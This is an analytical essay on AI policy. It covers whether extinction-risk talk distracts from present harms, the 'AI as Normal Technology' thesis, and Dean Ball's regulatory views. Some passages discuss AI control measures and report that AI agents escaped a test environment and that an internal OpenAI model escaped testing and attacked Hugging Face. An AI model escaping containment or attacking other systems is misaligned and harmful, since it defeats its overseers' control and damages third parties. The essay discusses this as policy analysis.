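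A legislator who accepts that attention to catastrophes takes attention from bias has a reason to spend more time on bias, perhaps by dropping a frontier bill and taking up one on discrimination by hiring software. To justify dropping both bills, she needs another premise, such as that existing law already covers discrimination or that new rules would cost too much. Gebru and Bender would reject that premise. A company that relies on it should have to defend it and should be able to name a bill on present harms that the company supports.

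The two kinds of harm are also hard to separate. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. Those issues included cyberattacks, which are also among the main risks that the American frontier laws address.

### The argument in premises

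Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from newspaper interviews, blog posts and a 2023 editorial in Nature. Its premises are that talk of existential risk has four effects, and that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

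| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion | No evidence, and ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask for self-regulation | Partly, though academics, politicians and campaigners are also prominent | Probably not, since executives already had money and influence |
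| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies |
| Politicians focus their proposals on future AI | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence contradicts it |

They are most convincing on investment. ChatGPT's release probably increased both investment in AI and fear of it, so the two would have risen together even if neither caused the other.

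They are less convincing on companies. They point out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the company's biased image generator "unacceptable" in 2024 and took it offline. But a company that responds to an embarrassing product could still prefer to discuss distant risks with legislators.

They cite Governor Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, as evidence that politicians were resisting rules on catastrophic risk. They wrote that in January 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, so his veto no longer shows such resistance.

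The way they write the argument also makes it easier to defeat. Their second premise refers to all four effects together, but a critic could say that any one of them is enough to distract people. And an unsupported causal claim may still be true. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some distraction is possible, for example if people who fear extinction see little point in cleaning bias out of training data. They conclude that the claims are "largely unsupported". (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.)

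### What the experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in 2024 and reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, registered their hypotheses in advance, and allowed each person to take part only once.

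The researchers assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group on existential risks, one on immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one on AI's benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

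The table gives the effect of reading about existential risk, compared with reading nothing. The figures in brackets are p-values, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses at once. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of a real effect.

| What people rated | Study 1 (US) | Study 2 (US and UK) | Study 3 (US) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
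| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If existential risk distracted people from present harms, the numbers in the last four rows should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and thought AI was more capable of causing them.

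The exception is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which is what the critics would predict. The fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. But half of the participants in Study 2 were British and all of those in Study 3 were American, so an effect specific to Britain remains possible.

The study has other limits. Its participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and they read five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also rate every harm highly, without having to trade one off against another.

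### Why public concern doesn't settle the question

Legislators do have limited time. A committee that holds a hearing on biological weapons can't use the same morning for one on facial recognition, even if all its members care about both. Foundations have fixed budgets. The critics' complaint is mostly about institutions like these, so Hoes and Gilardi's results largely don't address it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

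Institutions could also neglect present harms because of how they define their work, even if the public kept worrying about bias. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers what would happen if "AI safety" came to mean only the prevention of future catastrophes. Funders would give lower priority to research on present harms, officials would not consult the experts who study them, and developers could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

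Something close to this happened in Britain in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. British regulators still deal with discrimination, so the decision doesn't show that the country as a whole gave it less attention.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) treat the effects on political agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

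### News coverage and money

Research on news coverage gives the critics some support. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage focused more on danger after ChatGPT came out, and that journalists more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying what they were. Such vague warnings are of little use to a job applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm.

Catastrophic risks don't dominate news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news from six regions and found that it favoured societal risks and risks to legal rights. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found an emphasis on social, economic and environmental risks. Right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use, a category that covers both scams and weapons. Neither study shows how much more coverage present harms would have received if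 nobody had mentioned extinction.

The Future of Life Institute had received over $600 million by 2024, according to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Groups that work on present harms have far less. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work. This gap alone does not show a distraction, which would require evidence that money moved from present harms to catastrophic risk.

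Funding for work on present harms seems to have grown in 2023, when warnings about extinction became prominent. A 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues cite compared grants from before and after the warnings. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three. The research institute that Gebru founded got $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two in August 2023. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these decisions may have been made too early to reflect any change in priorities.

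In the same analysis, Google searches for algorithmic bias and for most of the critics rose or held steady after the warnings. The analyst also used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in extinction from that of interest in AI generally, and estimated that more searches about extinction went with slightly more interest in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly less in copyright. The model assumes that no other factor affected both kinds of search, which is very unlikely. The analyst, who works in AI governance, called the evidence weak.

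The analyst came to think that the dispute was unproductive and that both sides should argue about the size of the risks instead. That seems right, and it is why this form of the long-timeline argument depends so heavily on when advanced AI arrives. Time spent on extinction risk is wasted if extinction is a remote fantasy, but some loss of attention to present harms may be worth accepting if extinction is a real prospect within a decade.

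### What took up politicians' time

The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, say that the summit and the G7's Hiroshima process on AI prioritised speculative catastrophes and drew attention away from pressing social problems. Three of the summit's four round tables on risk dealt with extreme risks, and the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were a better place to address present harms.

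Domínguez Hernández and colleagues support their objection with a review of 167 papers that identifies 14 categories of risk and harm, including discrimination, toxic output and the exploitation of workers. The review shows how much evidence the summit could have discussed, but not how much attention governments gave those harms before or after it.

In the United States, legislators seem to have neglected present harms for other reasons. Leach analysed six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony, mostly from the technology industry. She found that three ideas drew attention away from current harms: that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to beat foreign rivals. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away but did not expect a pause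 in development. Leach's conclusions rest on one researcher's reading of the transcripts, and she did not count how long senators spent on each subject. Still, two of the six hearings were about present concerns, namely journalism and election deepfakes.

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied reports by AI committees in 18 American states, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. If talk of extinction dominated state politics, it should appear in those reports.

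| Risk | Share of the 18 reports that mention it |
| --- | --- |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% |
| Misinformation | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% |

The committees did neglect some harms, but mostly because they concentrated on AI's benefits. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report on how fully it discussed the benefits and risks of AI in various sectors. For government services, discussion of benefits scored 30 out of 36 points and discussion of risks scored 21. No report mentioned any risks in farming.

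### Did frontier laws displace other laws?

Three states have passed frontier AI laws, and each has also recently passed laws on AI's present harms. The table gives examples and is not a complete list.

| Legislature | Frontier law | Examples of laws on present harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | SB 53, September 2025 | AI-generated intimate images (2024), companion chatbots (October 2025) |
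| New York | RAISE Act, December 2025 | AI-generated intimate images (2024) |
| Illinois | Signed July 2026 | Discrimination by AI in employment (2024), AI used as a therapist (August 2025) |
| US Congress | None | Take It Down Act, on intimate images (May 2025) |

California is the clearest case. Newsom signed SB 53, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the first US state statute aimed at frontier developers, and signed the chatbot law two weeks later.

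Laws on present harms multiplied in the years when warnings about extinction were most prominent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps 63 state laws and one federal law that relate to AI-generated intimate images. Some of these laws began with a scandal. In October 2023, fake nude images of students circulated at Westfield High School in New Jersey. After parents and victims campaigned, New Jersey made deceptive deepfakes a crime in April 2025, as *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts. Congress passed the Take It Down Act a month later.

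California passes so many laws on every subject that it would probably lead on both kinds of AI rule even if each frontier bill displaced a bill on something else, so its lead isn't a proper test of the distraction argument. A better test would be to examine bills on present harms that died in committee and check whether legislators ran out of time because of a frontier bill. The test would also have to cover enforcement, since California's attorney general enforces SB 53 with staff who could be working on other cases.

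Where rules on present harms have stalled, the cause seems to have been their cost to business. Colorado, which had no frontier law, passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 but postponed its start date in 2025 after companies objected. The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of risk. According to *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), it bans practices such as social scoring and sets strict duties for AI in hiring, education and policing. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported, while the Commission was preparing to use the Act's rules on general-purpose models against OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU postponed the duties in response to complaints about compliance costs and unfinished technical standards, although the outcome seems to match critics' fear that catastrophic-risk rules would distract from present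 harms.

In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban was the largest recent threat to state rules on present harms, and it would also have blocked most state laws on frontier AI.

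## Does "AI as normal technology" depend on long timelines?

People can treat AI as a normal technology without believing that powerful AI is far off. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. The AI Futures Project says the public knows them as the people who think "AI will be slow". But they think AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, and most of their case against licensing and bans on open models would still stand if AGI arrived next year. Their case would be much weaker if AI could escape human control, and in that case it matters more when AGI arrives.

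By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously while remaining tools that people controlled.

### Why they expect slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods (such as large language models) from the applications that companies build with them and from people's adoption of those applications. Methods can improve quickly while applications and adoption lag far behind.

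"AI as Normal Technology" cites a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, largely because complex models are hard to test for safety. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

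Adoption is slow even where mistakes matter less. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power did not show up clearly in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers.

Software is an awkward case for *AI as Normal Technology*. Olivia Helens notes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that programmers at some companies now write very little code by hand. Narayanan himself acknowledged in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk in Seoul, that AI was forcing programmers and AI researchers to adapt first. But programmers are used to new tools and can quickly check whether code runs, so their experience may be a poor guide to how AI will spread in hospitals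 or courts.

The economic argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and the date is not one of its decisive premises. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they expected slow effects even if AI's abilities continued to advance rapidly. They found it strange that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025. By their reasoning, neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether someone agrees with them.

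### Control by ordinary engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, rather than its intelligence. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they concentrate on giving those systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop the systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

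"AI as Normal Technology" proposes controlling AI with methods that engineers already use. Auditors can check a system before and during its use, and monitoring can alert people when it behaves oddly. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and the principle of "least privilege" limits a system's access to what its task requires. People don't have to approve every decision, because that would cancel out most of the benefits of automation.

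"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts that companies will test AI systems on small jobs before trusting them with big ones. If a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before letting it run a factory.

For this reason, "AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research could still show the true risk to be zero. Catastrophic misalignment is when an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions. An example of a speculative risk is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements effectively ruled that out. The risk of nuclear war is different, because it depends on future events that nobody can measure now.

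Helens thinks AI is more like nuclear war, since the danger depends on billions of choices about how to use it. She is right about misuse, but researchers could find out whether a model trained in a particular way hides its aims, so part of the risk is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

"AI as Normal Technology" is optimistic about control partly because it predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Helens cites a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people when it had personal information about them. Neither refutes the prediction yet, because the projection is about matching forecasters rather than outperforming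 them, and the people in the study lost nothing by being persuaded.

Narayanan and Kapoor also count AI-assisted people as part of the human team. Helens objects that this makes their claim true by definition, because any improvement in AI improves the human team too. A fairer test would limit the human team to simple automated tools, as their original prediction suggested.

### What they want governments to do

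Narayanan and Kapoor doubted estimates of AI risk in 2024, so they recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions about AI were wrong. They want governments to fund research on risks, collect evidence about how people use and misuse AI, and, above all, build resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

They divide the measures for resilience into four groups.

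| Group | Examples | What if AI becomes superintelligent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthening society | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Building knowledge and expertise | Research on risks, transparency requirements, technical experts in government | Still helps |
| Preparing for specific harms | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and researchers | Still helps |
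| Spreading AI and its oversight | Open models, competition, several regulators instead of one | Could make AI harder to control |

The second and third groups include much of what California's SB 53 requires. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators should focus mostly on uses of AI, but they make an exception for transparency. They support transparency laws, even though their work on slow diffusion could be cited to oppose such laws.

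"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI, for example through licences to build or distribute models, bans on publishing weights and controls on exporting chips. It argues that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits. It also argues that nonproliferation would leave everyone dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one could affect every product built on it. The paper compares this to the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

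### The exchange with Derek Thompson

The American journalist Derek Thompson agreed with much of this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He pointed out that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' employment and pay were still rising, despite predictions that AI would replace them. But he didn't think the argument extended to AI's dangers.

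Narayanan and Kapoor replied two weeks later in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee. He concludes that governments may need "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

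They answered that their original essay had made two separate arguments. They expect jobs to change slowly because companies take a long time to adopt new technology. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They don't claim that slow diffusion protects against misuse, since a criminal can use a model the day it comes out, without waiting for any organisation to adopt it.

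It is consistent to accept the view of jobs in "AI as Normal Technology" and reject its view of safety, as Thompson did. Its argument about misuse also doesn't depend on a long timeline, since it would apply just as well if AI could already do most office work.

They give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

- It restricts activity because of anticipated harm instead of demonstrated harm, especially when less restrictive options exist.
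- It places the burden on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the developer of a tool that criminals misuse.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more of these signs an intervention shows, the stronger the justification it needs. None of them is about when AGI will arrive. The table applies them to four American measures.

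| Measure | Anticipated harm? | Burden on developers? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department directive on Fable 5, 2026 | Yes | Yes, heavy | Yes |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executive order on early access to models, 2026 | Yes | Light, because it is voluntary | Yes |
| SB 53, 2025 | Partly, though it also collects reports of real incidents | Light | No |

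The signs are a useful guide, but how much an intervention restricts people matters more than how many signs it shows. The executive order shows at least two, yet when Narayanan and Kapoor discussed rumours of such an order, they rated it fairly low on their scale and thought it could give defenders time to prepare.

### What a few months are worth

Narayanan and Kapoor say that rivals, especially governments, can match the best AI models within months, and that publicly available models are at most a few months behind. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the hard-to-get material that nuclear weapons need. To hold the technology back for longer, governments would have to restrict open models and even paid access to private ones.

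They also cite the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software. Officials imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released an encryption program. The government eventually relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The value of a few months depends on who can use the model during that time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new model helps attackers do $2bn of damage a month until defenders fix their systems, and that defenders need six months with the model to do so.

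| Who gets the model first | Months of exposure | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone at once | 6 | $12bn |
| Defenders, four months early | 2 | $4bn |
| Nobody for four months, then everyone | 6 | $12bn, but later |
| Attackers, four months early | 10 | $20bn |

A restriction that gains only four months can therefore prevent two thirds of the damage if defenders get the model first, but none if the restriction applies to everyone equally. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos resembled the second row. The government's order on Fable 5 was closer to the third, since Anthropic ended up shutting the model down for everyone.

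The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions can weaken defenders. According to the newsletter Platformer, the company could not use frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic to defend itself, and turned to Chinese models instead. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. The case is also an argument for giving defenders special access, which doesn't require releasing a model to everybody.

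A lead of a few months matters more if timelines are short, because faster progress widens the gap between models. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, a model three months behind the leader can complete tasks only about 60% as long, compared with 84% if the doubling took a year. Fast progress therefore strengthens the case for giving defenders a brief head start, even if it doesn't make a permanent restriction enforceable.

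### Can defenders keep up?

Thompson's worry about unforeseen abilities is hardest to answer for cyberattacks. In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor say that software has for years been "superhuman" at finding vulnerabilities. Fuzzers, for example, test a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone could download these tools, but they mostly helped defenders, who had better access to their own systems and used the tools to find flaws first.

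They admit that such transitions were painful. When the internet was new, a 15-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. The comparison with fuzzers also overlooks that a fuzzer finds a fault and stops, whereas OpenAI's agents found ways out of a test environment and then broke into another company. Anyone who expects AI agents to help defenders as much as fuzzers did has to show that defenders can respond as quickly as the agents attack.

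Narayanan and Kapoor's own work on diffusion makes this harder to show. Defenders have to adopt new tools, retrain staff and replace old software, and the 2025 essay says that organisations do this slowly, particularly where mistakes could do serious harm. The 2026 reply lists schools, hospitals and power grids among the badly defended places. Slow adoption helps a hospital worker who fears losing her job to AI, but it weakens the hospital's security. If models become dangerous quickly while hospitals adopt defences slowly, attackers have the advantage for longer.

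"AI as Normal Technology" could answer that someone has to fix those hospitals anyway, since restrictions will fail sooner or later. That is a strong reason to start now, but not to reject temporary limits that would reduce the damage in the meantime. The paper accepts that such limits might help in the short run.

They are more optimistic about biological weapons, since an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and develop practical skills. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures apply whether or not an attacker uses AI and don't depend on predicting which model will be dangerous, so they are probably the best answer to Thompson's concern about unforeseen abilities.

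The weakest part of their case is government inaction. They admitted in May 2026 that the federal government had done little to build resilience. It had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, measures that people on both sides support. The encouraging sign they could cite was a letter in which members of Congress asked for better coordination on cyber risks. No federal law had followed by early December.

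Narayanan and Kapoor blame this on the way American government works. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, any of which can cause delay, whereas a president can restrict a company on his own. They warned that policymakers who didn't invest in resilience would end up taking extraordinary measures that were more burdensome and less effective. About three weeks later, the Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic.

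Peter Salib's question about bills also applies here. Someone who rejects a restriction because resilience would be better needs some reason to expect governments to pay for resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor offer little beyond saying that the work is necessary. Legislators who take their advice should fund resilience before voting down the restrictions, or they may end up with neither.

### Does resilience help against loss of control?

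Resilience works better against criminals than against AI systems that escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much of the same protection works against both, since a power station that can resist a human hacker is also harder for a misbehaving AI system to attack. That is plausible for systems about as capable as skilled people, but less reassuring for a system that can find new weaknesses faster than people can repair old ones.

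Helens doubts that ordinary controls will be strong enough. AI companies are in a race, so even those that care about safety have a reason to take risks, and she says a single failure could be disastrous. She also notes that the American armed forces already use AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis, but competition between armies may be the strongest pressure to give AI dangerous powers.

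The attack on Hugging Face tests Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise mainly when companies deploy AI, rather than while they develop it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack primarily to a research model that the company used only internally. That model escaped during the kind of testing that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to catch bad behaviour. Rules that apply only to the use of AI products would not have covered it.

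Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security would have prevented the attack, since OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards on infrastructure that the models could exploit. This reply fits their view that control is an engineering problem, but it also suggests that a law should cover what happens inside AI companies before a product exists. Some of the measures they support, such as incident reports and audits, could do this without requiring a licence.

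If "AI as Normal Technology" is wrong, its support for open models could do the most damage. The paper concedes that encouraging open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, so this policy fails the paper's own test that a policy should do no harm if the paper's assumptions are mistaken. It recommends pursuing the policy cautiously and being ready to change course. A government that changed course could stop the next release, but it couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded.

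Helens nevertheless accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about resilience and decentralisation could survive her objections. She thinks AI is so unusual that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their weapons. She objects mostly to the word "normal", arguing that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike anything before it. The political scientist Yascha Mounk made a similar point when he interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion (2026), saying that something on the scale of electricity still seemed fairly abnormal. Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

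The AI Futures Project disagrees more deeply with Narayanan and Kapoor. It expects AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years, in a loop that would make their assumptions about AI's limits irrelevant. In the longer text of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they reply that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because a system that can improve its own design still needs data from the real world and people to give it access to their organisations.

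By July 2026 Narayanan was describing the framework more cautiously, telling an audience in Seoul that it was correct and useful "unless and until" a discontinuity, for example through self-improvement, made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He said he took self-improvement seriously but wasn't very worried about it. He was still presenting the thesis in October, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

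Their advice therefore depends more on when self-improvement arrives than on when AGI does. If self-improvement is decades away, encouraging open models now carries little of the danger they concede. If it could come in two years, they would have very little time to notice and change course, though their support for transparency, incident reports and better defences would be unaffected. Their evidence that it isn't imminent includes the study in which scientists rejected both of the AI agents' research papers. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes their August 2026 article on the study, in which they claim only that AI agents can't do open-ended AI research "yet".

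## What did sceptics do when they shortened their estimates?

Dean Ball is the best-documented sceptic who came to expect dangerous AI sooner. He became more supportive of regulation, though mostly of light rules. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024, supported SB 53 in 2025 and proposed outside audits of the leading AI companies in 2026. He still objects to requiring companies to get government permission for each new model, even though he thinks superintelligence will very probably arrive within 20 years.

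If long timelines were a decisive reason to oppose regulation, sceptics who shortened their estimates should have changed their position. Checking this requires dated statements, from before and after the change, of when each person expected powerful AI and which rules they supported. Many opponents of early rules, such as Zoe Lofgren and Tim Davis, can't be checked this way because they gave no date for powerful AI when they made their case.

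### What changed Ball's mind

Ball began writing about SB 1047 in February 2024, a day after its text came out, in a post titled "California's Effort to Strangle AI". In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said he moved closer to the bill as legislators amended it and ended up only moderately opposed. He still thought its liability provisions were premature, disliked its computing threshold, and was less sure than its supporters about what the catastrophic risks were.

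In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball used it a little and concluded that superhuman coding, or at least superhuman mathematical reasoning, was "well within sight". He told 80,000 Hours that this changed things significantly, though he later decided he had been slightly too optimistic about the method. He attributed his support for SB 53 to this change in his view, the late amendments to SB 1047, and better mutual understanding with the people behind SB 1047.

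Ball's change of mind is weaker evidence about timelines than it first seems, because the bill had changed too. The California Assembly's analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* points out that it dropped SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harms, one of the parts Ball had thought premature. After the veto, he had told a Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was a good idea in general. He might have backed a bill like SB 53 in 2024 if anyone had proposed one.

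We also can't say how many years his forecast moved, since his 2024 essay on timing gave no date.

The release of o1 made powerful AI look closer, which weakened the first premise of the long-timeline argument, but it also strengthened the third, that early rules would be badly aimed. SB 1047 counted the computing power used to train a model, while o1 got better when it had more computing power to think with after training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. Ball therefore had a new reason to want rules, but also a new reason to dislike SB 1047.

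### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball responded by proposing, with the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, that frontier rules should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. They wrote their paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), before Ball joined the White House, where he became the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan.

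Their sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they say the figure is only an illustration. They prefer spending to computing power as a threshold partly because it is easier to define. Under a computing threshold, regulators have to decide whether to count computing power used to generate training data or to repeat a failed training run. If a model keeps learning after its release, they also have to decide whether running it counts as training it.

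A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that companies would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

They compare AI companies to banks. Regulators can approve a medicine once because a medicine that leaves the factory safe rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later, but a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's controls fail. AI companies are like banks because they keep operating and changing their systems after release, and because some of the risks have little to do with any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal an algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

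The attack on Hugging Face a year later supports them, because OpenAI blamed it mainly on a model that it had not released.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are also wary of regulating uses. In 2025 Texas considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk assessments when AI influenced decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

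The main weakness of their proposal is that dangerous abilities could spread to companies that spend far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, beyond heavy investment in making critical infrastructure more resilient. They also don't say how strict the rules should be. They think at least some transparency requirements are warranted, and they describe stricter options, up to the constant supervision that nuclear power plants face, without endorsing any of them. Both say they are quite uncertain about the facts that would decide this.

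The proposal is still a good reply to people who say it is too early to know what to regulate. The largest AI companies are likely to change much more slowly than their models, so a rule that applies to the companies could survive a change in technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think a chief task of regulation for now is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks, and that work is useful whether AGI is five or thirty years away.

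### A short timeline and a case for waiting

By December 2025 Ball's timeline was short. He told 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was over 80%, maybe 90%, and that AI was on course to reach it in five to ten years or a little longer. In his 2024 essay he had granted that a short timeline to AGI might well need a new kind of policy. Yet he said in the interview that governments could do small things now but not "big ambitious steps".

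One of Ball's reasons was that nobody knows what form the technology will take. An AI system that learns on the job might have an enormous working memory, in which case governing it would be much like governing today's models. Or it might rewrite its own weights as it goes, which would create quite different risks. He didn't want laws that assumed either one.

He also worried about locking in a bad arrangement. Open models might prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, or they might turn out to be terrible, and he thought it was too early to settle the question by law.

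For Ball, the approach of AGI is also a reason to put off ambitious rules, which is the reverse of the long-timeline argument. He expects AGI to change the nature of government itself, and he asked why anyone would go to great effort to extend ageing institutions to govern it. But the companies will build AGI while the old institutions are still in charge, so someone has to govern that period with the institutions that exist.

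Wiblin pressed Ball on why he kept his forecasts out of his policy advice. Doctors sometimes recommend one thing to patients but would do another in their place, and Wiblin thought patients would often prefer to hear what the doctor would do. Ball replied that he would bet on his forecasts in financial markets, but that being 60% or 70% confident was not enough to recommend policies that affect many people. That standard is sensible for a ban but too strict for a cheap rule that legislators can easily reverse, which could be worth having even if the forecasts were much less likely to be right. Ball's support for SB 53 suggests that he agrees.

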